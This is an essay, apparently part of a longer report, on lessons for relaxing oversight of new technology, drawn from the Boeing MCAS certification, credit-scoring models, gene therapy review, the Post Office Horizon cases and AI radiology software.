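In 2012 Boeing tested how pilots would cope with a runaway stabilizer during a tightening, high-speed turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would react too slowly and raise the failure's rating to catastrophic. Boeing kept the lower rating and recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

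The test did not reproduce the later accidents, which began in ordinary flight soon after takeoff. Boeing rated the failure hazardous during the extreme maneuvers in the test, but only major in ordinary flight. Even under the hazardous rating, the system itself needed a failure rate of only 1 in 10,000 to reach the required 1 in 10 million, because Boeing assumed a 1-in-1,000 chance that an aircraft would be in that extreme part of its flight range. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that this is not the industry's standard method.

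Still, the slow pilot should have cast doubt on the four-second assumption everywhere. The assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allows one second to recognize a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study behind these figures. The three-second figure dates back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming. In a NASA experiment that the review cites, active airline pilots took much longer than the guidance allows, even for events they expected.

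Boeing's simulator tests also made the problem easier by moving the stabilizer without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the failed sensor's bad reading also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to pick out one problem from several, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how this would affect their response.

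In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, but the "major" rating did not require Boeing to add a second sensor. If Boeing had accepted that pilots could realistically react slowly and had rated the failure "catastrophic", relying on a single sensor would have been unacceptable.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the official process, but that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs (Department of Transportation OIG, 2021). An unfinished FAA review after the first crash had also found no breach of the rules. Extending an old function, giving it a modest rating and assuming a standard reaction time could each look reasonable to the person who approved that step. Nobody at the FAA had considered the larger movement, the single sensor and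 a slow pilot reaction together.

### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and took back all the approvals connected with the MCAS redesign. The FAA (2020) reports that its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. More generally, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This removed the need for the four-second assumption, which is much better than finding a more accurate number.

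In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must check assumptions about human behavior before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. The law also penalizes managers who interfere with employees doing certification work for the FAA.

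These changes address the failures directly, because disclosure requirements now depend on what a system can do. The rule for modified aircraft has been slower to change. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists its recommendation to update that rule as open.

### Flying by hand

MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, so the pilots in both accidents were flying by hand when it pushed the nose down. Critics of automation have long worried that pilots forget how to fly by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

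The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

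The study tested only sixteen pilots, and only once, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. But its results suggest that practicing only steering wouldn't address the more serious weakness. In 2013, the FAA had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. The MCAS emergencies also required a quick diagnosis, and pilots could hardly practice diagnosing a fault in software their manuals didn't mention.

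### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed going further, with one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, explain why. They drew on published research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments, one on sleep and fatigue and the other on equipment failures. An earlier simulation had suggested that a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. Existing sensors are less reliable than a colleague, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. The sleeping pilot can't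 help immediately either, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. (Their own experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance, but it had few participants.)

The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error was corrected only after the other pilot came back. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the solo periods would last two to two and a half hours and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits.

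None of this shows that solo cruising would cause more crashes. Some of the doubt comes from missing evidence, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use. But those who want to remove the second pilot should bear the burden of proof. Waiting seems unlikely to sacrifice much for now, since Rutten and colleagues expect little economic benefit unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours.

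EASA now plans to have airlines use the new monitoring and workload-reducing technology with both pilots still on duty. It will consider letting one pilot fly alone during cruise only if data from those flights show that the technology improves safety.

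## Credit scoring, from suspect statistic to standard tool

By the end of the 1970s, statistical scores had taken over much of the human expert's work in consumer lending, and most of the largest American banks and card issuers used them to decide who could borrow. Congress wrote a test of statistical soundness into law in 1976, and the test still applies. But models built on scores failed badly in the subprime mortgage market, partly because lenders had stopped asking about the things the scores left out.

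### How a scorecard works

A credit score is a number that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) says that large stores and finance companies began using credit scores in the late 1950s. Before then, loan officers judged each application, often against a series of requirements such as a maximum ratio of debt to income. Failing one requirement could lead to rejection, however strong the rest of the application was. With a score, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and identical applications get the same result.

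To build a scorecard, an analyst takes a sample of old accounts and labels each one "good" or "bad", usually according to whether the borrower defaulted. Bad accounts are scarce, so analysts oversample them, and a traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500. The analyst then derives possible predictors, sometimes hundreds, from applications and credit records. The best predictors stay in the model, each with a weight, and an applicant's score is the sum of the weighted values.

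On many scorecards the points stand for odds. Suppose that a score of 600 means 30 good accounts for every bad one, and that every 20 points double the odds. Then

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 30)

A borrower with a score of 640 has 120 to 1 odds of repaying, or less than a 1 percent chance of default. At 560, the odds are 7.5 to 1 and the chance of default is about 12 percent. The lender picks the cutoff. If it earns $500 on a good account and loses $6,000 on a bad one, it breaks even at odds of 12 to 1, which is a score of about 574.

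With credit scoring, assessing a few million applications costs little more than assessing a few hundred. The Federal Reserve thought that without scoring, lenders probably could not have offered small revolving loans on a mass scale at 2007 rates. A rule requiring a loan officer to review every application would therefore have made these loans much scarcer or more expensive. But loan officers could sometimes spot mistakes in a credit record that a formula would treat as correct.

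### The soundness test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and two years later Congress added race, age and several other traits. Because age helped to predict repayment, Congress let lenders keep using it in any scoring system that was "demonstrably and statistically sound", provided they did not mark down elderly applicants for their age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines elderly as 62 or older and sets out the criteria for a sound system.

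To qualify, a credit scoring system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from the reasonably recent past. Its developer must have built it to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes and validated it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must then revalidate it periodically, for example by checking default rates in each score band, and adjust it if its predictions weaken. A lender that buys a scorecard must test it on its own borrowers once there are enough of them. If the scorecard fails, it no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it works for others.

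This was much lighter than premarket review, since no regulator had to approve a scorecard before a lender used it. A system had to pass the soundness test only if the lender wanted to score age. A lender whose system failed could keep using it, but the law then treated the system like a loan officer's judgment, with tighter limits on how age could count. The regulation also doesn't define "periodically." But it rightly required evidence from results for the lender's own applicants, renewed as conditions changed.

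### What examiners found

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. By 1997 scoring had spread to mortgages and small-business loans, and the OCC's examiners were finding problems. In a bulletin to the banks' chief executives, the OCC (1997) called scoring models effective tools "if used properly". Managers had to understand their models thoroughly, use them only for their intended purpose and revalidate them regularly. If a model's performance got worse, they had to respond, such as by moving the cutoff or developing a new model.

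Some banks had applied models to products, applicants or regions the models weren't developed for, without checking that they worked there. Others had staff who lacked the training to monitor a model, or records too poor to validate one. Examiners also found too many overrides, in which a loan officer goes against the score, and models that used factors that might be illegally discriminatory. The OCC didn't report how common these faults were. Most of them came from how banks used their scorecards, and a developer's tests would not have revealed them.

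By then many lenders were also buying generic scores, which a vendor calculates from credit bureau records and sells to many lenders. The best known is the FICO score. Examiners came to ask less about these products than about a bank's own models. Under the federal agencies' fair-lending examination procedures of 2009, an examiner looking at a custom scorecard was to find out which population it came from, every variable it used and any revalidation. If loan officers used a standard bureau score as one of their criteria, the examiner needed to cover only the vendor and its advice, the bank's reasons for its cutoff, exceptions to the cutoff, and monitoring.

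The shorter list made sense because it would be wasteful for thousands of banks each to analyze the same score, and wide use gives people more chances to notice faults. But a score that is accurate in general can still suit a particular loan badly. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, point out that FICO scores measure the chance of trouble within two years. They cite research showing that the scores' power to predict mortgage defaults drops by about 25 percent over three to five years. Mortgage lenders still came to rely on the scores more and more, even though their loans can run for thirty years.

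### The default model that stopped working

Rajan and colleagues studied why statistical models had badly underestimated defaults on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit histories. The models relied on "hard" information that an outsider can verify, such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). A loan officer can also gather "soft" information, for instance that an applicant's job looks shaky or that an appraisal seems inflated. This takes time, and a lender that sells the loan has much less reason to spend it than one that keeps the loan, because investors can't verify the officer's impressions and won't pay for them.

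Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and loan-to-value ratio, and ten of them would default if given a loan. A loan officer interviews them all, spots six of the ten and turns them down. The lender makes 94 loans and four go bad, or 4.3 percent, so a model fitted to these loans will predict a 4.3 percent default rate for similar borrowers. The lender then starts selling its loans and drops the interviews. It lends to everyone in a similar group of 100 applicants, and ten default. The score and the model haven't changed, but the model now predicts fewer than half of the defaults.

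Rajan and colleagues looked for this effect in subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006, using a database that by the end covered over 90 percent of those that lenders had securitized, or pooled and sold to investors. The securitized share of new subprime loans rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent over the period. For each year they fitted the equation

interest rate = α + β₁ × credit score + β₂ × loan-to-value ratio + error

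and calculated R², the share of the variation in interest rates that the score and the ratio account for. It was about 3 percent in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. In 1997, then, nearly all the difference between one borrower's rate and another's came from something else, presumably including what loan officers had learned. By 2006 two numbers accounted for half of it.

Default predictions became less accurate as lenders relied more on credit scores, which would be hard to explain if lenders did so because the scores had improved. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35 percent of subprime loans on average, and applied it to loans made from 2001 onwards, when the average was about 70 percent. The model predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as securitization increased. The shortfall was largest for borrowers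 with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, and smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets, about whom a loan officer had less left to learn.

Meanwhile, the average credit score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 to 636, so anyone watching only the scores would have thought borrowers were getting safer.

A model often does worse on new loans than on those used to build it, and the researchers ran a placebo test to see whether this alone explained their result. They fitted a model to low-documentation loans from the early part of the period and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still low. The prediction errors averaged about zero.

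Falling house prices can't fully explain the model's errors, because it already underpredicted defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. They almost certainly contributed to the errors on loans from 2005 and 2006. In a stricter version of the analysis, Rajan and colleagues kept refitting the model to more recent loans and added the change in statewide house prices over the two years after each loan. About 50 percent of the prediction error remained, even with this information about future prices, which no lender could have had. House prices didn't necessarily cause the other half, because refitting to newer loans would also have captured some of the change in lenders' behavior.

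The study has no figures on how much each lender securitized, which is a real weakness. It could only compare years across the whole market, so the effects of anything else that changed along with securitization, such as outright fraud, could be mixed in. Still, the errors were largest where a loan officer's knowledge would have been most useful, so lost information is probably a large part of the explanation.

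If so, some of the models' good record in the 1990s was due to loan officers whose work did not appear in the data. Anyone who judges an AI component by its results while people still screen its cases faces the same problem, because those results depend on both the component and the people.

Periodic revalidation would have caught the subprime failure only after a delay, since borrowers take months or years to default. In November 2007, the rating agency S&P raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by roughly 60 percent, but the price of supposedly very safe subprime securities had been falling since July.

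### The 2026 guidance

In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on managing the risks of all bank models. They and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The OCC no longer has separate examination guidance for credit scores and covers them under the same general advice as other statistical models.

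The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) retains much of what the OCC wanted in 1997. Under the guidance, banks should give each model a clear purpose, normally validate it before first use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. They should consider further analysis before putting a model to a new use. The same principles apply to vendor models whose code is secret. How much work a bank does depends on how heavily it relies on the model and what it uses it for. The agencies expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

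The bigger change is in how strictly the agencies hold banks to the guidance. In 1997 the OCC wrote that managers "must" revalidate their models. The new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards", and a bank will not draw supervisory criticism for ignoring it. Examiners can still act if poor handling of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. That keeps the strongest sanction but weakens the early warning, since an examiner would want to raise a lapse such as a skipped validation before any loans go bad. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has cited the risks from AI in calling on regulators to scrap a wider set of limits on supervisory criticism.

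The guidance covers traditional statistical models, such as scorecards, and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as machine-learning models that predict defaults. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote leaves banks to govern these tools through their own risk management. The newest models therefore get the least guidance, which is the opposite of special scrutiny.

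American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the exclusion, arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for any fixed framework. It adds that the 2011 guidance dealt only with the risk of using bad models, while the new version also recognizes the risk of not using models at all. The worry about fixed rules is reasonable, since the 2011 guidance stayed in place for fifteen years. Supervisors have still paid attention to AI in the meantime. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that examiners had begun asking about it in routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said regulators were stepping up their efforts.

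Critics reply that banks have to work out the hardest questions alone. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint and cites a 978 percent rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That percentage means little, because hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

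The critics have the better case, mainly because the guidance is so general. Defining a system's purpose, testing it and monitoring its results make sense for a chatbot as well as for a scorecard. Since none of this is enforceable, including generative AI would have placed little burden on banks.

In November, the OCC moved some way towards the critics by issuing a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI, including in credit decisions (OCC, 2026). The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", following an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary products already in use. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight. By those criteria, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff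 write drafts.

The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly, which is a good answer to the argument that AI moves too fast for written guidance. But the framework represents only the OCC's position, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no enforceable standards for banks. In April the three agencies also promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI. On July 9, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

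### Unequal effects

A scorecard can predict accurately and still reject far more applicants from one group than another. The 1997 bulletin warned banks about this "disparate impact". For decades Regulation B recognized an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if its practice had a discriminatory effect it could not justify. The test was well suited to scoring, because it is hard to prove a discriminatory motive when the weights come from a statistical procedure.

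On April 22, 2026, five days after the new model guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes the effects test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the rule's effective date as July 21. The Bureau holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. The plaintiffs in the National Fair Housing Alliance's May complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), argue that this contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed another suit on October 29.

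The rule is in force while the courts consider it. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs in the May case did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and that written arguments are scheduled to run until January 12, 2027. It predicts that the loser will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well side with the Bureau, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports claims based on disparate impact. Mortgages are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 does allow such claims.

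Lenders now have less legal reason to look for unequal effects in credit cards and car loans, and outsiders will struggle to find them. Credit records don't identify a borrower's race, as the Federal Reserve noted in 2007, and Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about it outside mortgage lending.

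## Two deliberate decisions to end special rules, in gene therapy and computer evidence

Credit scores became ordinary over several decades, as lenders and examiners got used to them. In contrast, formal decisions ended the special rules for gene therapy in the United States and computer evidence in England and Wales. Both decisions followed expert advice. The American decision removed one of several overlapping reviews. After the English decision, defendants faced a presumption that computers work properly, and courts went on to convict hundreds of people on figures from a faulty accounting system.

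### A committee that met in public

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, often using a modified virus to carry it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had a special committee to review it, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Policywise's *The gene therapy watchers* dates the committee to 1974 and links it to the Asilomar Conference, where scientists debated the safety of combining DNA from different sources. Once researchers began proposing human trials in the 1980s, the committee examined each plan at a public meeting. An institution that took NIH money for such research could not start a trial without NIH approval.

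The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to clear each trial, but it generally must keep a sponsor's files confidential. The committee's meetings were therefore the main place where patients, journalists and rival researchers could learn what a trial involved.

By the mid-1990s many proposals resembled earlier ones, and researchers complained about needing approval from two federal bodies. In 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee. He kept it after objections, but in 1997 the NIH gave up its power to approve trials. The committee could still discuss unusual proposals in public, but the FDA alone decided whether trials went ahead.

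Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, which he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for an early safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which nobody expected to cure him. Researchers infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

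The committee approved the trial in 1995, when it still had its veto, so the loss of that veto doesn't explain his death. The reporting of harm was a clearer failure. The FDA said that the Pennsylvania team had not promptly told it about serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers. The NIH then asked everyone running trials with the same type of virus for their records and learned of 691 serious adverse events, meaning serious harm to a patient during a trial, whatever caused it. Researchers had reported only 39 of them, about 6 percent, to the NIH on time.

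Many of these patients were already very ill, so gene therapy may not have caused most of the events. But the NIH could not look for a pattern without the missing reports, and the FDA could not publish those it had received. In 2000 the NIH restored part of the committee's role. Researchers planning an unusual trial had to wait for the committee to finish its review before they enrolled anyone, though the FDA still made the final decision.

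### Ending the review

The NIH later withdrew in stages from reviewing trials. Kahn and Mastroianni, in *Sunset on the RAC*, trace the decision to a 2014 report by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. The committee had recommended that the NIH stop reviewing trials routinely. From April 2016, the local bodies that vet a trial had to say in writing whether they thought the national committee should review it, according to the NIH's *RAC Revisions Factsheet* (2016).

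In August 2018 the heads of the NIH and the FDA, Francis Collins and Scott Gottlieb, proposed ending the committee's review of individual trials altogether. *The Next Phase of Human Gene-Therapy Oversight* (Collins and Gottlieb, 2018) argued that federal oversight had to change as the field did, and that much of it was duplicated. As evidence that gene therapy had matured, they said the FDA had approved three treatments and had more than 700 active applications to test others (quoted in MDedge, a medical news site). The NIH (2019) added that no other area of clinical research faced this double review and reporting.

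The number of applications shows that the FDA had plenty of practice, but it is little evidence about safety. The argument from duplication is better because it depends only on another competent body making the same check, not on gene therapy being safe.

The NIH ended committee reviews and the registration of new trials without waiting for public comments. Advarra's *Proposed Changes Released for Review of Gene Therapy Research* told researchers at the time that this was "effective immediately". Young counts 43 public comments, some for and some against the change. The final version of the change, in April 2019, also ended the annual and safety reports that researchers had sent to the NIH, and closed a national database of gene-transfer studies.

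Young notes that the change put more responsibility on institutional review boards, the ethics committees that approve research on people. A local board sees only its own institution's trials, so it could easily miss a reaction that has occurred once at each of five hospitals. The FDA can still spot such a pattern, because sponsors must report to it, but outsiders have much less chance of checking whether the agency has done so. A shared record of harm also costs little to keep and doesn't delay trials, so closing the database is harder to defend than ending the case-by-case review.

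In *The RAC Retires after a Job Well Done*, James Wilson calls the committee's oversight essential to the field's progress and argues that 2018 was the right time to end it. Wilson had attended the committee's meetings since the late 1980s and had directed the institute that ran Gelsinger's trial.

Several ordinary controls remained. A new trial still needs FDA clearance. Marshall University, for example, also requires approval from its institutional review board and its biosafety committee, which looks at the risks of handling the genetic material. The NIH renamed the national committee and made it a public forum on emerging biotechnologies.

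### The rule on computer records

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer record inadmissible in England and Wales unless the party relying on it met a two-part test, which the Ministry of Justice reproduces in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the record inaccurate because someone had misused the computer. It also had to show that the computer "was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the record.

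Courts did not make this very difficult. In the early 1990s the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a witness familiar with a computer could vouch for it without being an expert. In that case, a store detective had vouched for a computer connected to the store's tills.

The Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal Section 69 and put nothing in its place. It thought the section missed the main causes of error, because most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from someone entering wrong data. Computers were also becoming too complicated to certify, and someone who received a printout from another organization might know nothing about the machine that produced it. The Commission thought repeal was safe because courts already presumed that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers, were working properly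 unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The practical complaints were fair, but the Commission drew the wrong conclusion from them. If a system is too complicated for its owner to certify, a defendant who has never seen inside it has even less chance of finding a fault. And if most errors are obvious, the errors that reach court are likely to be the ones that are hard to notice.

Parliament repealed Section 69 in 1999, and from 2000 courts applied the presumption to computers. A court now assumes that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. The party relying on the computer then has to prove that it was.

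### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, across its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, generally had to make up any shortfall with their own money. If Horizon showed that cash was missing, the Post Office could also investigate and prosecute the subpostmaster without involving the police.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Parliament quashed most of these convictions all at once in May 2024.

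In principle, a subpostmaster only had to point to evidence of a fault. But that evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs and detailed transaction data. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains that a defendant is unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system. The Post Office also denied for years that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, when they could.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, repeatedly called the helpline about shortfalls he couldn't explain. When the Post Office sued him for about £25,000, he had to represent himself, and the judge found nothing wrong with Horizon. An order to pay £321,000 in costs bankrupted him. Seema Misra, in Surrey, had a lawyer and a computer expert, but the expert never got all the data he asked for. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

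The presumption is also weakest in the cases that lead to prosecutions. Suppose that a network has 10,000 branches, and in one year the software creates a large false shortfall in 20 of them, while someone steals from another 20. The presumption that the software worked properly is correct for 99.8 percent of all branches, but it is wrong for half of the 40 with shortfalls, which are the only ones the company investigates.

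Only a joint lawsuit by 555 claimants, with outside funding, got enough of Fujitsu's records into court. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so.

People disagree about how much of this was due to the presumption. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, by a journalist who has followed the cases closely, mentions that he knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. He explains that it could still matter, because if a court starts by assuming that the computer was right, the defendant in effect has to prove that it was wrong.

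The old rule might not have protected many subpostmasters either. The Post Office could probably have met its test with the witness statements that Fujitsu employees were still signing long after the repeal, which used the wording of Section 69 to say that Horizon had been operating properly.

An earlier Post Office program called Capture, which branches used in the 1990s while Section 69 was still in force, gives more reason for doubt. According to the parliamentary record *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Hansard, 2026), the campaigning peer Lord Beamish said that Capture ran from corrupted floppy disks and that "the program was wrong". He said fewer than 30 Capture convictions were under official review. The courts have not yet decided whether those convictions were wrongful, and *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that the Post Office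 was still contesting an appeal in June.

A certificate that a computer was working is only as reliable as the knowledge and honesty of the person who signs it. A rule forcing the Post Office to hand over Horizon's record of known faults would have helped subpostmasters more than one requiring such a certificate.

### Trying to bring the rule back

Peers have been trying to remove the presumption since at least April 2024, when Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment to a data bill and a Labour peer added her name in support. By December that Labour peer was the minister answering for the new government on the same question, and the government did not accept the change (Hansard, 2024). In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice, which had already studied the problem for more than five years, asked the public for evidence.

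Successive governments have objected that almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence and that prosecutors could not prove every machine was working. Kidron replied, as recorded in Hansard, that evidence so pervasive can't be allowed to "remain above the law".

The objection is a good reason not to bring back Section 69 word for word, since that could require proof for every text message, but it is a poor reason to do nothing. The Ministry of Justice itself suggested covering evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's alert, and leaving out messages, photographs and other material that a device only records. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the Lords about a letter in which the minister described stricter rules in France, Germany and India. He pointed out that criminal justice in those countries had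 not "ground to a halt", although the letter's short description can't show how strictly their courts apply the rules.

AI is another reason against simply restoring the old wording. PROBabLE Futures, a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both Section 69 and the presumption were out of date, because police now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching program can work as designed and still pick the wrong person. A court would not discover the mistake by asking whether the program was "operating properly", but it might if it asked how often the program is wrong about faces like the defendant's.

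In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring Section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, then withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed a milder version that would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it or reasonably could. Otherwise, courts would have to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable. This largely addressed the worry about volume, and the Conservative spokesman agreed that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear", according to Hansard. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, after the minister indicated that she would rather act through the rules of court. The bill became law in April without it.

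The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). Members approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft's stated aim was to improve compliance with existing law on hearsay and computer records, a much narrower change than removing the presumption. The next set of rules, made on June 29, contains nothing on computer evidence.

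The committee may not be able to go much further. In June it said its rules could not decide what expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, which judges make. The presumption is also common law, so removing it would probably take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court.

### Why one was easier to restore

| | Gene therapy | Computer evidence |
|---|---|---|
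| Who held the failure data | Research teams and the FDA, and until 2019 the NIH | Fujitsu and the Post Office |
| Who could challenge the technology | The FDA and local boards, and until 2018 a public committee | Any defendant in principle, but few in practice |
| What remained after repeal | FDA clearance, ethics review and biosafety review | The right to produce evidence of a fault |
| Time to restore scrutiny | About a year for part of it, after Gelsinger's death | Over 26 years since repeal, with no return by June 2026 |

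After the special review of gene therapy ended, somebody with technical knowledge and legal power still had to look at each trial. In the Horizon cases, the people with the least access to the system had to find its faults, while the two organizations that knew most about those faults had a strong interest in defending the system. Post Office staff also told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble, which made it harder for them to find out that others were.

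The NIH could act quickly in 2000 because it had weakened the committee without abolishing it. The members still met, researchers still had to report, and a single agency could change the requirements. A death in a trial is also easy to recognize as harm, whereas each conviction of a subpostmaster looked like more evidence that the thefts shown in Horizon's records were real.

English courts have had a quarter of a century to build their routines around the presumption. Computer records were a fairly unusual kind of evidence in 1984, but they now appear in nearly every prosecution, so the same safeguard would be far harder to bring back. This is the problem Collingridge described, and here the courts' dependence on computer records grew after the safeguard was removed.

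Neither the NIH in 2019 nor Parliament in 1999 specified in advance what event would bring back the old checks. Gene therapy may be harder to put back under special review next time, because the NIH would have to rebuild its database and resume collecting safety reports before a new committee had much to review.

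## What exactly is to be trusted, and the FDA's test for AI radiology

After Parliament repealed Section 69, English courts presumed that computers in general were working properly. The presumption covered both shop tills and the Horizon accounting system, although the good record of tills was no evidence that Horizon was reliable. Anyone considering lifting the checks on an AI component can avoid this mistake by first writing down exactly what they propose to trust.

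American officials have repeatedly faced the question over software that reads medical scans. In 2021 they proposed exempting whole types of this software from premarket review, and in 2025 a company asked them to exempt makers whose software had already passed once, but neither exemption took effect.

### From a whole technology down to one version

A decision-maker can trust a technology (AI that reads X-rays), a maker, a product type (software that looks for lung nodules), or one version of one product with a stated use and stated permissions. There is more evidence about a broad category, since many hospitals have used some kind of AI on X-rays, but much of it is about products other than the one being considered.

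Suppose a hospital has used version 3 of a program for a year, and everyone is satisfied with it. The program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. Of 10,000 emergency patients, 500 have a collapsed lung. The program flags 450 of them, along with 475 of the other 9,500, so nearly half of its flags are correct. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the 50 patients the program missed wait longer for a diagnosis but can still get one.

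The hospital then lets the program clear normal-looking scans by itself to save time. The year of good results came from the program and the radiologist together. Without the radiologist, those 50 patients now go home with a collapsed lung, even though the software and its accuracy haven't changed.

Or suppose an employer uses version 3 for routine checks on apparently healthy workers, of whom 10 in 10,000 have a collapsed lung. With the same accuracy, the program finds nine of them and wrongly flags about 500 other people. Fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct, and staff will probably soon start to ignore them.

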